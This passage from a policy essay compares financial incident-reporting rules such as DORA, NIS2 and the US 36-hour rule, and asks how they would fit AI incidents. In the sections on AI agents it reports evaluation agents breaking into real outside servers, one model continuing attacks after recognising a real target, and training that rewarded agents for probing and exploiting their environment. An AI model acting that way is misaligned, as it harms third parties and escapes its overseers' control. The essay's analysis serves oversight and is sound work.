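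| US 36-hour rule | Within 36 hours of determining that a notification incident has occurred | None | None |

The European Commission, which set DORA's deadlines, wanted them to match NIS2's as far as possible, but the two laws treat long incidents differently. Under DORA, a firm must update its intermediate report once normal service resumes, and each update restarts the one-month deadline for the final report. Under NIS2, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, an organisation still handling the incident when its final report is due files a progress report instead, then files the final report within a month of finishing its work on the incident.

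If a DORA deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday, many smaller firms may file by noon on the next working day. Banks, stock exchanges and clearing houses get this extra time only for the final report. Any firm that can't meet a deadline must tell its supervisor before the deadline passes, and explain why.

### What each stage is for

DORA's first notice requires little information that a bank would have to research during an outage. The bank describes the incident, says when and how it discovered the problem, and lists the thresholds the incident met and the countries affected. It also says whether it has activated its business continuity plan. It gives the incident's origin only if known. This is enough for a supervisor to decide whether to step in immediately and whom else to alert.

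NIS2's early warning is even shorter. The directive, as reproduced by Springlex, requires it to indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. According to ILR, the Luxembourg regulator, the authority also has to respond quickly, giving the organisation feedback within 24 hours where possible.

The second report lets the supervisor judge how serious the incident is and whether to take measures. By then, a firm covered by DORA must say when the incident began, which business processes and infrastructure it affected, what techniques any attacker used, and what temporary fixes are in place. NIS2 requires an initial assessment of severity and impact, plus any technical traces of an intruder.

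DORA's final report gives the incident's root causes, the dates when the firm resolved the incident and dealt with those causes, the costs, and any link to recurring incidents. The supervisor can use these details to check whether the firm has fixed the underlying fault.

US rules require a single notice, in which the bank only has to tell its regulator that a notification incident has occurred. The bank can give notice by phone or email, and there is no form to fill in. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC expect it to share whatever general information it has at the time.

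### Why the US clock starts with a determination

The three US agencies had first proposed starting the 36-hour clock when a bank "believed in good faith" that a notification incident had occurred. Some commenters liked this wording because it protected a bank that honestly but wrongly concluded it had nothing to report. One worried that a test of reasonable belief would invite regulators to second-guess decisions staff made quickly and without key facts. Others found good faith too subjective and asked how a bank should establish it.

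The agencies agreed with the critics and changed the standard from belief to determination. The new standard is attractive because a determination is a decision that someone makes and can write down, whereas a belief forms gradually and at different times in different people. The change was also one of several meant to reduce unnecessary notices, since a bank may believe many things in the first hour of an outage that turn out to be false.

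The drawback is that the bank controls when the clock starts. The agencies said they did not expect a bank to reach a determination as soon as it noticed a problem, and that it could take "a reasonable amount of time". Suppose an outage begins at 9 a.m. on Monday and the bank schedules a meeting for 9 a.m. on Thursday to decide whether the outage must be reported. Its notice is then due at 9 p.m. on Friday, four and a half days after the outage began. The bank has not lied, and a regulator who objects must argue afterward that three days was an unreasonable amount of time to take over the decision.

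Firms do have motives for thinking slowly. The Financial Stability Board's *Recommendations to Achieve Greater Convergence in Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), from the body that coordinates financial regulators internationally, lists fear of reputational damage and of closer scrutiny among the possible causes of late reports. (It also lists more innocent ones, such as poor detection and muddled internal procedures.)

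The agencies kept the 36-hour deadline because the notice requires no assessment or analysis, and because they had narrowed the definition to severe incidents. Commenters had asked for 48 hours, 72 hours, or, for banks with under $20 billion in assets, at least five business days. One wanted the clock to start only after the bank had finished its urgent repairs. The agencies also encouraged banks that provide critical services to continue their practice of same-day notice. A bank that doesn't have to prepare an analysis has less reason to delay, though it may still worry about the questions that follow.

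### DORA's second clock

DORA also has a trigger that the firm controls, because the four hours run from the firm's own classification. The 24-hour limit from awareness is there to stop a firm from putting that classification off. If a firm classifies an incident as major $c$ hours after becoming aware of it, its first notice is due at hour

$$
D(c) = \begin{cases} \min(c+4,\ 24) & \text{if } c \le 24 \\ c+4 & \text{if } c > 24 \end{cases}
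$$

A firm that classifies the incident as major at hour 3 must report it by hour 7. One that classifies it at hour 22 has only two hours left. But a firm that classifies it at hour 30 has until hour 34, because the European Commission wrote a separate rule for incidents not classified as major within the first day. Oddly, this gives a firm that classifies an incident at hour 25 four hours to report it, while a firm that does so at hour 23 gets one.

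A rule like this was necessary because an incident can look minor on Monday and turn out on Wednesday to have corrupted customer records. It would be unreasonable to treat the firm as late for not reporting before it knew. But the rule also means that the 24-hour limit is not absolute.

Two other features of DORA make stalling riskier than it is in the US. The first notice must state when the firm detected the incident, so the supervisor can see at once how long the firm took to report it. Most of DORA's thresholds are also numerical, which gives supervisors figures to cite that US examiners lack. If the logs show that 15% of clients had been locked out for two hours by Monday lunchtime, a firm that classified the outage on Wednesday will have to explain the delay.

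The wording of the trigger also affects when the clock starts. DORA's 24 hours run from when the firm becomes aware of the incident, whether or not it yet thinks the incident is major, whereas NIS2's run from awareness of a *significant* incident. Under NIS2, an organisation could therefore argue that it knew about the intrusion but not its significance. ILR's guidance, however, allows an early warning when the organisation cannot yet define the impact and the incident may prove not to be significant. The Financial Stability Board reports that several financial regulators have gone further and informally told firms to report before an incident reaches the threshold, because so much is uncertain in the first 24 hours.

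### The missing final reports

The best available evidence on whether firms meet the later deadlines is a gap in the 2025 data. When the European Supervisory Authorities closed their count on 5 February 2026, about 15% of the major incidents notified in 2025 had no final report. The 3,383 incidents they did count would then be about 85% of the total, so

$$
\frac{3{,}383}{0.85} \approx 3{,}980 \quad\text{and}\quad 3{,}980 - 3{,}383 \approx 600 \text{ missing.}
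$$

The estimate is rough, because the authorities also rejected about 7% of submissions in their data checks.

The cutoff was fair for ordinary cases. A firm that became aware of an incident on 31 December had to send its first notice by 1 January, its intermediate report by 4 January and its final report by 4 February. So if an incident ended quickly and the firm filed no updates, a report still missing on 5 February was either late or held up somewhere between the firm, the national supervisor and the EU database.

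Incidents from the end of the year can't account for the whole gap. Firms notified roughly 330 major incidents a month on average, so the 600 missing reports represent nearly two months of incidents. Unless December was exceptionally busy, some of them must concern incidents from November or earlier.

The missing final reports don't mean that 15% of firms broke the rules. An incident still open in January might have had no final report due, since each updated intermediate report restarts the one-month deadline. Some firms may also have later decided that their incident wasn't major. The authorities seem to think some reports are overdue, because they plan to help national supervisors find such cases in 2026, but they haven't published how many there are or how old they are. There is also no way to tell whether firms missed reports because they couldn't find the cause in time or because they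 neglected the paperwork. The figures also come from the regime's first year.

The 85% figure also calls for caution, because a final report can arrive on time and still have the wrong diagnosis, and the published figures give root causes only in broad categories such as "human error" and "system failure". The figures do suggest that banks can meet a deadline of about a month for most failures of their computer systems, though a fair number of reports are missing even for these.

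### An AI agent under each clock

Suppose a developer gives an AI agent a programming test, and on day 0 the agent enters another company's server. Nobody notices until day 20, when an employee reviewing the logs sees a connection that should not exist. By day 35 the developer's investigators understand how the agent got out and what it did, and they close the gap the same day.

The table applies each rule as though it covered the event. Deadlines are in days since the break-in, and a month counts as 30 days. The middle column assumes the log review on day 20 starts the clock. The last column assumes the developer can delay the start until it understands the incident on day 35.

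| Rule | Clock starts on day 20 | Clock starts on day 35 |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | First notice by day 21, intermediate report by day 24, final report by day 54 | First notice within four hours on day 35, intermediate report by day 38, final report by day 68 |
| NIS2 | Early warning by day 21, notification by day 23, final report by day 53 | Early warning by day 36, notification by day 38, final report by day 68 |
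| US 36-hour rule | Single notice by day 21.5 | Single notice by day 36.5 |
| Code of Practice (cybersecurity breach) | First report by day 25, final report by day 95 | First report by day 40, final report by day 95 |
| SB 53 (California) | Report by day 35 | Report by day 50 |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Report by day 23 | Report by day 38 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | "Without undue delay" |

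In the New York row, the 72 hours are assumed to run from discovery, as California's 15 days do. Both state rows apply only if this break-in is a critical safety incident, which it probably isn't. The table omits the Code's four-weekly updates because the developer resolves this incident before the first one is due.

The trigger determines which column applies. Under the Code, the clock starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. That is almost certainly day 20, because a developer reading its own agent's logs knows whose agent it is. A US bank in this position would have a decent argument for day 35, or at least for some day well after day 20. Under DORA, the developer would be aware of an incident on day 20 and ought to classify it within a day. If it failed to, the rule on late classification would move it into the last column, and it would have to explain the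 delay.

The columns are 15 days apart in most rows, far more than the difference between a 24-hour and a 72-hour limit. The total delay before the first notice is the time to detect the incident, plus the time to decide that it counts, plus the time to file. In DORA's worse case, these take 20 days, 15 days and four hours, so the strict-sounding four-hour limit makes up less than half a percent of the total.

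### Clocks that need quick detection

No rule in the table produces a report before day 20. This matters less for banks because their worst failures are easy to notice. The European Supervisory Authorities observe that people use payments and online banking in huge numbers every day, which makes firms more likely to detect a disturbance quickly. An intruder can hide in a bank's network for months, but cybersecurity incidents made up only a tenth of the 2025 reports.

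For AI agents, 20 days may be optimistic. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) dates the earliest of Claude's intrusions into three organisations to April. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, so the oldest had gone unnoticed for between 12 and 16 weeks. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by publication had not noticed either. Had DORA applied, Anthropic could have met the 24-hour limit with a report sent about three months after the earliest intrusion.

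Accounts of the Hugging Face case differ on how long discovery took. According to Küsters's summary of OpenAI's conference talk, the models' conduct came to light about two months late. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, which relies on public reporting, puts roughly a week between the agent's escape and OpenAI's realisation that its own testing was responsible. The two figures may cover different periods, since the conduct could have begun well before the escape. In the law firm's account, the victim had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its role.

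Worse, a clock that starts with awareness gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. A company that checks its agents' logs daily and one that checks them quarterly can both comply, though the second may report months later. Automated monitoring also makes it unclear when a company becomes aware. A program might flag the connection on day 3, with nobody reading the alert until day 20. If the clock starts on day 3, every monitor a company installs adds legal risk. If it starts on day 20, the company can avoid the deadline by understaffing the team that reads the alerts.

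A duty to review agent logs at fixed intervals would help with this, but a shorter deadline would not. If a weekly review caught every break-in the logs reveal, and developers had to report each one within 72 hours of finding it, a regulator would hear of it within ten days. In the example above, the first notice would arrive by day 10, instead of day 21 under the quickest existing rules. Anthropic writes that real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs would have helped to surface its problem sooner.

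### The short first notice

Staged reporting also suits AI incidents. Financial regulators adopted it because of uncertainty about what had happened, and that uncertainty is greater with AI agents. A developer may need weeks to work out what happened but can report on the first day that something did. The Financial Stability Board recommends that financial authorities in general use phased reporting, because an institution's first priority is to bring the incident under control. A developer trying to stop an agent that is operating across other people's servers has the same priority.

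California's 15-day deadline looks long by comparison, but it has some merit. A bank supervisor who hears of an incident within hours can arrange help or alert other banks. It is less clear how an AI regulator would use a report that early. California's definition also requires developers to judge whether deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and they should have more than a day to do so.

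But the events of July 2026 show that early notice can be useful even when the regulator has no action to take. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic started a review in response two days later, and within a day found what it had missed since the spring. The warning helped because Anthropic was running similar tests with a similar weakness. If OpenAI had told only a regulator, and the regulator had passed the warning on, the effect could have been the same. Each week of delay would have left Anthropic's tests running with an open path to the internet for another week.

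Anthropic also did not need 15 days to establish that its models had entered real systems. It identified the incidents on a Friday and notified its testing partner and the three organisations on the following Monday. This is only one case, and Anthropic knew what it was looking for. A developer that notices an odd connection by chance might take longer to tell whether a server is real or simulated. Even so, a few days seems enough for a notice that says an agent appears to have entered an outside system and that the developer is investigating.

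Leaving the time limit open, as Article 55 does, is riskier. OpenAI, for example, waited a month before telling the Australian government about the Medicare portal. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some further evidence. It found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 self-driving car incidents in a public database built on media reports. A few very late entries could have raised that average, and it measures how long incidents took to reach the public record, not how long companies took to tell a regulator. But slow detection is unlikely to explain the delay, because a car crash is obvious at once.

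### Why the cause can take longer than a month

The final report is the part of DORA's incident reporting that fits AI worst. The cause of a bank outage is usually something engineers can inspect. In February 2025, the eurozone's central payment system went down for about ten hours because a storage component failed in a way nobody had seen in similar systems. Even that fault was in a piece of hardware, and the operators restored service by switching to a second site.

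An AI incident can have a cause of this kind and a deeper one as well. On 30 July, a week after it began looking, Anthropic reported that the immediate cause of its intrusions was a misunderstanding with its testing partner that had left machines connected to the internet when they should have been sealed off. That explanation would have been acceptable as a root-cause report and well within the deadline, but it doesn't explain why one model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real while another stopped. On DORA's timetable, with awareness on 23 July and no updates, the final report would have been due on 27 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes an in-depth analysis still under way.

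OpenAI took about as long to find a possible link between part of its own incident and training. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken, and they sometimes earned rewards for it. This finding came out on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and it was still tentative. To confirm it, a developer might have to retrain a model without those rewards and see whether the behaviour disappears. At full scale that could take months and cost a great deal, and a cheaper test on a small model might not be conclusive.

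A strict one-month limit would push developers to report whatever cause they can prove in a month. The regulator would receive many accurate final reports about misconfigured networks and would tell everyone to check their network settings. The training problem would go unreported, even though it is the one that could recur wherever the model is used.

This is the strongest reason for AI law to allow more time than DORA does, and the Code of Practice largely gets it right. Its final report is due 60 days after the company resolves the incident, with updates every four weeks until then, however long the investigation takes. The weakness is that the deadline depends on what counts as resolving the incident. A developer could call the incident resolved when it closes the network gap, which would start the 60 days before anyone has looked at training. It could also keep the incident open indefinitely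 because it never fully understands the model.

A requirement modelled on NIS2's progress report could avoid this problem. On a fixed date, perhaps 60 days after the first notice, a developer could have to state the causes as it then understands them, separating what it has confirmed, what it suspects and what it has not yet examined. If it had not yet examined whether training was a cause, it would owe another statement on a set date, even if the network gap had been closed for months.

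## Who reports, to whom, and how one event becomes many reports

When a supplier causes a bank's service to fail, it isn't obvious which company the reporting deadline should apply to, because the supplier knows what broke and the bank knows which customers lost service. DORA and the US 36-hour rule both require the bank to report to its supervisor, but they treat the supplier differently.

Under DORA, each firm affected by a supplier's failure must judge whether the incident is major for that firm. If it is, the firm files its own report describing its own losses. The European Supervisory Authorities mention in a footnote that, under certain conditions, a third-party provider may instead file one combined report on behalf of all the affected firms. The published figures for 2025 don't show how many providers did so.

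The US agencies gave suppliers a separate duty. A company that provides services to banks must warn each affected bank as soon as possible once it determines that an incident has materially disrupted those services for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to. Each bank then assesses how badly the incident hurts it and decides whether to notify its regulator. The supplier doesn't have to make that assessment because it often can't. The same software failure may stop most of one bank's business and only a sideline at another.

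The provider must notify a person the bank has designated or, if there is none, the bank's chief executive and chief information officer, whatever its contract with the bank says. Some commenters thought 36 or 72 hours would be a reasonable deadline for providers, but the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC did not want banks to wait that long for news of a serious outage.

The weakness of this arrangement is that regulators hear about a supplier's failure only through its customers. One commenter suggested that significant providers notify the agencies directly, but the final rule doesn't require this. If a provider that serves 300 banks goes down, the agencies might receive anywhere from zero to 300 notices. Since a notice needs no details, a bank could file one without naming the supplier. Agency staff would then have to work out that the notices concern the same failure.

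### What the 2025 figures count

In 2025, 29% of the major incidents that European financial firms reported stemmed from a failure at a third party. The European Supervisory Authorities count technology suppliers, other financial firms and infrastructure operators as third parties. Almost a third of major incidents (1,056) affected countries beyond the one where the firm reported them, and about 8% (roughly 270) affected more than ten countries.

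Two events produced peaks in the monthly totals. The first was the failure of TARGET2, the eurozone's central payment system, on 27 February. The failure also stopped securities settlement for about eight hours and delayed some salaries and pensions. A bank whose payments were stuck could have to report a major incident even though its own computers worked. TARGET2 belongs to the Eurosystem (the ECB and the eurozone's national central banks), so the ECB was receiving reports about the failure of a system it helps to run.

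The second event was the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April. The data centres of major banks and insurers kept running on backup generators, and online services stayed up. But many customers had no internet connection to reach them, branches lost power, and shops' card terminals lost their connection or ran out of battery. Supervisors would have known about the blackout without any reports, but each firm could tell them how it had coped, which is a good reason to ask every firm for a report.

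The total of 3,383 major incidents is therefore a count of reports, not of events. The number of separate events is unknown, but the figures put some limits on it. About 981 of the reports concerned third-party failures. If each such failure led to $k$ reports on average, and every other report concerned a separate event, the number of events would be

$$2{,}402 + \frac{981}{k}$$

This gives 3,383 events if $k$ is 1, about 2,500 if $k$ is 10, and about 2,420 if $k$ is 50. Repeated reports of third-party failures thus inflate the total by about 40% at most. Their effect on the third-party share is much larger. At ten reports per failure, third parties would account for about 98 of 2,500 events, or 4% instead of 29%. The higher figure is the right one for a supervisor who wants to know how often a bank's trouble starts outside the bank, and the lower one for a supervisor who wants to know how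 often suppliers fail. (The formula is only approximate, because banks in the same group often share infrastructure, and one fault in it can also lead to several reports.)

Assessing incidents firm by firm can also hide an event. Suppose a supplier's fault locks out 5% of clients at each of 500 small banks for 90 minutes. No bank reaches DORA's thresholds of 10% of clients or two hours, so none has to report the incident unless something else makes it major. If each bank has 10,000 clients, 250,000 clients lose access and supervisors may never hear of it.

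The European Supervisory Authorities plan to link incident reports more closely to a central register of financial firms' technology contracts. This should make it easier to trace many reports to one supplier, though it won't reveal faults that no firm had to report.

### One attack, seven notices

Reports also multiply because several laws can apply to the same incident. Suppose criminals break into a cloud provider, copy a European bank's customer records and lock the bank's systems for six hours. The bank has a New York branch that uses the same provider. The table shows the first notices that could be due, including under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has its own rules on reporting breaches.

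| Who gives notice | Under which rule | To whom | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | NIS2 | National cybersecurity authority | 24 hours after awareness |
| Bank | DORA | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classification, normally at most 24 after awareness |
| Bank | GDPR | Data-protection authority | 72 hours after awareness |
| Cloud provider | US 36-hour rule | The bank's New York branch | As soon as possible |
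| New York branch | US 36-hour rule | Federal banking regulator | 36 hours after determination |
| New York branch | New York's rules for financial firms | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| New York branch | State data-breach laws | State attorneys general, where the law requires it | Varies by state |

The branch should also contact law enforcement and may have to file a report under the Bank Secrecy Act. If the stolen records belong to customers in several EU countries, more authorities may be involved. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for national governments, acknowledges that a company may have to report the same event to authorities in several member states.

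Some of this duplication is reasonable, because a banking supervisor needs to know whether the bank can still make payments, and a data-protection authority needs to know whose records the thieves took. But some of it serves no purpose. The European Central Bank (2026) shares legal responsibility for some personal data with the eurozone's national central banks, and it says one breach of that data could lead to as many as 22 notifications, which would probably be similar or identical.

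### The EU's single entry point

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single EU portal for incident reports as a remedy. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the AI omnibus that became law in July 2026. Companies would submit their reports to the portal, which would pass them to the right authorities. ENISA would run it. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* calls this principle "report once, share many". According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*, the portal would cover six sets of rules, including DORA, NIS2 and the GDPR.

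The European Central Bank supported the aim but asked lawmakers to leave DORA out of the shared portal. Its main objection is that banks would still have to prepare separate reports. A bank that loses customer data, for example, would prepare one for DORA and another for the GDPR, with different categories and procedures, and send both to the same place. A DORA report can also set off crisis procedures, so an extra system between the bank and its supervisor could delay the response. Banks had also only just paid for the systems they needed to comply with DORA.

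France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the portal. Their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026) argues that an EU portal would complicate reporting for most organisations, because they operate in only one or a few member states. It also warns that a central store of incident reports from 27 countries would attract hackers. The six governments wanted to align definitions, deadlines and templates first. Instead of the portal, they proposed a public website that would link each company to the authority it should report to, without collecting any reports.

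The ECB and the governments have an interest in keeping reports coming directly to them and their agencies, but they are right about the forms, because most of the work in reporting is classifying the incident and filling in the fields, and a portal removes neither task. There has been some progress on the forms. According to Czech comments circulated by the Council of the EU, a group of national authorities adopted common templates for NIS2 reports at the end of May 2026.

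The governments largely got what they wanted. They agreed a common position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It replaces the EU portal with a national entry point in each member state and an EU-level information point (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). It also contains provisions on cross-border incidents and on a more harmonised framework (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

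This is only a negotiating position. Talks can't start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which it had not done by 22 October. *Plenary round-up* (European Parliament Research, 2026), which covers Parliament's late-November session, lists votes on two other simplification packages but not on this one. So in early December companies still report under each law separately.

The proposed portal would also leave out AI incidents. Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* noted the omission, and *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, asked lawmakers to add the AI Act.

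### A common format without a common portal

The Financial Stability Board tried to standardise the information in the reports without changing who receives them. Its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), published in April 2025, is a set of standard information items for cyber incidents and other operational failures. The Financial Stability Board (2025) also released a data model so that computers can read the reports and check them for errors. If two authorities used FIRE, a bank could fill in the shared items once and send them to both.

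National regulators may adopt all, some or none of FIRE, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes finalised format for FIRE framework* (2025). This made agreement easier, but it means that FIRE reduces a bank's work only where regulators choose to use it. The Bank for International Settlements' *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026) explains that national reporting rules had developed independently over time, which is also why regulators may be reluctant to rebuild them. It is not yet clear how much difference FIRE has made, and the Financial Stability Board will review experience with it at a workshop in 2027.

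Organisations outside finance can use FIRE too, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). AI developers would need additional items, such as the model's version and the permissions of the agent involved. AI regulators have an advantage because their forms are new. From 2027, a single incident could require reports to the AI Office, California and New York. Those authorities could agree on common items now, before each builds its own database and has a reason to resist changing it.

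### Who sees an AI incident first

Financial and AI rules put the duty to report at opposite ends of the supply chain. DORA requires banks to report, but generally not their technology suppliers. Article 55 of the AI Act and California's SB 53 require the developer to report, but mostly not the companies that build on its model. When a shared supplier fails, a bank supervisor therefore receives many accounts of harm and has to infer that they have the same cause. An AI regulator may learn the cause from the developer but know little about the harm.

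Reports from only one end of the supply chain are not enough for AI. Sidhu and colleagues observe that signs of an AI incident are spread across cloud providers, partner companies and application developers, and that no single company can see them all. Who notices first depends on the kind of incident.

| Event | Who could notice first | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives harmful advice inside another company's app | The app's users | Which model the app uses, and whether it does the same elsewhere |
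| An agent enters a stranger's server | Whoever runs the agent, if they check its logs; otherwise the server's owner | The owner may not know that the intruder was an AI agent, or whose it was |
| A thief copies a model's weights from rented computers | The cloud host or the developer | The host may not know what the files contained |
| An update makes a model worse at one task everywhere | The developer, if it receives usage data | How much harm each customer suffered |

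A developer that publishes a model's weights may see none of this, because other people run the model on their own machines.

An AI rule modelled on the US rule for bank suppliers could require a developer that finds a serious fault in its model to warn the companies that use it as soon as possible, without first assessing the effect on each one. Those companies would check their own systems and tell the developer what they found. The developer should also notify the regulator directly, as the commenter on the US rule wanted for significant bank suppliers. With only a handful of developers and perhaps thousands of deploying companies, it makes little sense for the regulator to wait for the companies' reports.

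A general duty to report to the regulator as well would be excessive for most deploying companies. A small firm with a chatbot on its website has no compliance staff and can rarely tell a fault in the model from a mistake in its own instructions. The case for reporting is stronger when a deploying company learns of a death or another serious harm, because the developer may never hear of it otherwise. The company's report would also provide a check on a developer that doesn't look for harm.

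Outside victims are the hardest to fit into a reporting system. Banks have contracts with their suppliers, but Hugging Face, for example, was not party to OpenAI's test. A victim may notice an intrusion before the developer does, as Hugging Face apparently did, but can't be expected to identify the model responsible. It would be odd to impose a special AI reporting duty on everyone whose server an agent might enter. But victims that are banks or essential businesses often already have to report serious intrusions under DORA or NIS2, and the reporting forms could include a question about whether the firm suspects an AI agent. An AI regulator could then compare the answers with what developers had reported.

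The developer should have a duty to warn the victim. When a bank has no designated contact, the US rule's fallback is to notify the people who run it. That would work here too, since a developer can nearly always find out who runs the organisation its agent has entered. If a rule like this had covered OpenAI, a message to a general public inbox would not have satisfied it in the case of the Australian Medicare portal.

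Some harms are so diffuse that neither the developer nor the deploying company can detect them. Sidhu and colleagues argue that finding these harms depends entirely on the people affected, who may complain to a company, the police or the press. They add that researchers have done little work on how to help the public report, for example when someone lacks the technical knowledge to describe what went wrong.

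### Counting one fault in thousands of deployments

Sidhu and colleagues list counting the harm one model causes across many separate deployments as an open problem. The financial figures show the distortion that results when a regulator only counts reports. The distortion could be far worse with AI, because one model may serve many more companies than any banking supplier does.

Suppose a developer updates a model that 4,000 companies use to answer customers' emails, and the model then occasionally includes one customer's details in a reply to another. The leak exposes 9,000 people's details. Six hundred companies notice it, and 25 of them consider it serious enough to report. A regulator could count this as one incident, or as 25, 600, 4,000 or 9,000, depending on what it wants to know. It should count one to learn how often developers release faulty updates, and count the 9,000 people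 affected to judge how much damage the update did. The 25 reports mainly show how willing companies are to report.

A regulator could therefore open one file for each fault, and the developer and its customers would contribute to it. The file would record how many deployments used the faulty version, how many of them went wrong and how many people were harmed. The reporting threshold should apply to these totals. Otherwise 4,000 companies with two or three victims each might all stay below it, like the 500 small banks with their 90-minute outage.

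It is harder to decide which reports belong in the same file. The model's version number helps, but two companies using the same version can have unrelated problems, since each gives the model its own instructions and tools. The same fault can also persist across several versions. The regulator would often have to group reports provisionally and correct the grouping once the developer had found the cause. European supervisors face the same task with bank suppliers, but they will have a register of who buys from whom. No such register exists for AI models, although a developer that sells access through its own servers has a customer list that could be used instead.

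### When the AI fails inside a bank

Some AI failures are already reportable under financial rules. If a bank's AI fraud filter starts to reject legitimate payments and blocks 15% of the day's transactions for five hours, the bank must classify the failure like any other ICT incident, and it will probably count as major. DORA applies whether or not the faulty software uses machine learning. If 40 banks use the same filter, their supervisors could receive 40 reports.

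These reports would be hard to find afterwards because DORA's final report sorts root causes into five broad categories: malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error and external events. A faulty AI model would probably go under system failure, or under external events if a supplier ran it. One extra field recording whether an AI system contributed, and which model it used, would let supervisors separate these cases without a new reporting duty.

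DORA fits other AI failures less well. It defines an ICT incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. A lending model that wrongly rejects applicants from one ethnic group may run for a year without any such event. The AI Act would cover that failure more naturally, as a breach of fundamental rights, but its reporting duty for high-risk systems will have little practical effect before December 2027. Until then, a bank could have a serious AI failure that neither law clearly requires it to report.

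Trading algorithms raise a similar problem, because an algorithm can disrupt a market while its owner's systems work normally. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) proposes a global register for such cases. Financial regulators would file the entries using information firms already give them, so firms would have little extra to report. Regulators would have to file an entry when AI-driven trades moved a price by more than 5% or pushed trading volume more than 20% away from its 30-day average.

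The case for the register rests on a small search by Gupta and colleagues, who looked through regulators' websites for algorithmic trading errors since 2010 that they could attribute to AI-driven systems. They found 20, and none appeared in four public databases of AI incidents. This is decent evidence that databases built from news reports and public submissions miss incidents in financial markets. But the gap partly reflects the search's broad definition of AI. Some high-speed trading programs follow fixed rules, and the editors of an AI database could reasonably leave those out.

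Their test of the register is much weaker. They had only 20 real cases, so they used a program to generate 2,999 artificial records modelled on them, then looked for patterns in the artificial records. They conclude that the type of AI system influences trading more than the region does, and that risks spread uniformly across regions. But their statistical model explained only about 3% of the variation, and finding no regional differences in invented data is very weak evidence about real markets. The exercise does show that regulators could fill in the proposed form and run standard analyses on the resulting data.

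The register would also make it harder to count events, because Gupta and colleagues leave out all dates and times to protect firms' trade secrets. If regulators in eight countries each filed an entry about the same crash, a reader would see eight large price movements and could not tell whether they were one event or eight. That would be a serious flaw in a tool meant to detect risks that cross borders. The regulators could fix it by giving every entry about the same crash a shared reference number, which would link the entries without revealing the date.

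## What supervisors do with the reports

Once a supervisor knows which reports describe the same event, it can use them to help the firm that reported, to warn other firms and authorities, or to change the rules. Help has to arrive while the firm is still dealing with the incident, and a warning has to reach firms before they have the same problem. The supervisor can take longer to change a rule, but it needs enough comparable reports to see what is wrong with the existing one.

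### The route of a DORA report

Incidents often cross borders through a shared supplier. In *Regulators urged to use Dora reporting to track systemic risk*, an article on Risk.net, a senior risk manager described a cyber incident at a medium-sized technology company that affected several banks and payment institutions in Sweden and Finland. The manager wanted EU regulators to use DORA reports to identify systemic risks. If something similar happened now and a Swedish bank reported a major incident, DORA would send the information along this route:

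1. The Swedish supervisor acknowledges the report and passes the details to the European Banking Authority and the ECB.
2. Those two bodies consult ENISA and work with the Swedish supervisor to assess whether the incident matters in other countries.
3. If it does, the European Banking Authority alerts the Finnish supervisor, and the ECB tells central banks about anything that affects the payment system.
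4. The Finnish supervisor takes any measures it considers necessary to protect the stability of the financial system.

The authorities must pass the details on "in a timely manner" and send alerts "as soon as possible", but they have no deadline like the bank's four hours. The Finnish supervisor could then warn Finnish banks about the supplier, but DORA doesn't specifically require it to.

The Swedish bank may get little feedback on its report, because Article 22 requires the supervisor only to acknowledge receipt. The bank remains fully responsible for handling the incident, whatever advice it gets. The supervisor has some reason to keep its advice general, since it may later have to judge how well the bank handled the incident.

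It is hard to tell how often supervisors do any of this. Nearly all the figures in the European Supervisory Authorities' annual report describe what firms told supervisors. The report includes a count of major incidents with effects in other countries (1,056 in 2025), but not the number of alerts the authorities sent, how long these took to arrive or how many firms received feedback.

The first edition of the annual report came out on 3 June 2026, more than 16 months after the reporting rules began to apply and too late for banks to use as a warning. Banks can still use it to learn from other banks' mistakes, but it gives little detail. Its section on remedies has no figures and describes steps that most banks' technology staff could have guessed: firms typically restored service with a quick technical fix, then improved their monitoring, testing or management of software changes.

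The report describes only two incidents at length, the TARGET2 failure and the Iberian blackout, and both were already public. Two other events in May 2025 affected enough firms to raise the monthly total, but the authorities don't say what they were.

Reports have been more useful for changing the rules. The European Banking Authority reduced PSD2 incident reporting requirements in 2021, after more than three years of reports. DORA requires the European Commission to review the law by January 2028, including whether reporting of cyber threats should stay voluntary.

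### The reply that NIS2 promises

Under NIS2, an organisation that reports an incident is entitled to more help than a bank is under DORA. Suppose a water company finds ransomware on its network and sends an early warning. The national authority or response team must reply with initial feedback, within 24 hours where possible. If the company asks, it is entitled to advice on limiting the damage and to further technical support from the response team. If the attack looks criminal, the reply must also explain how to report it to the police.

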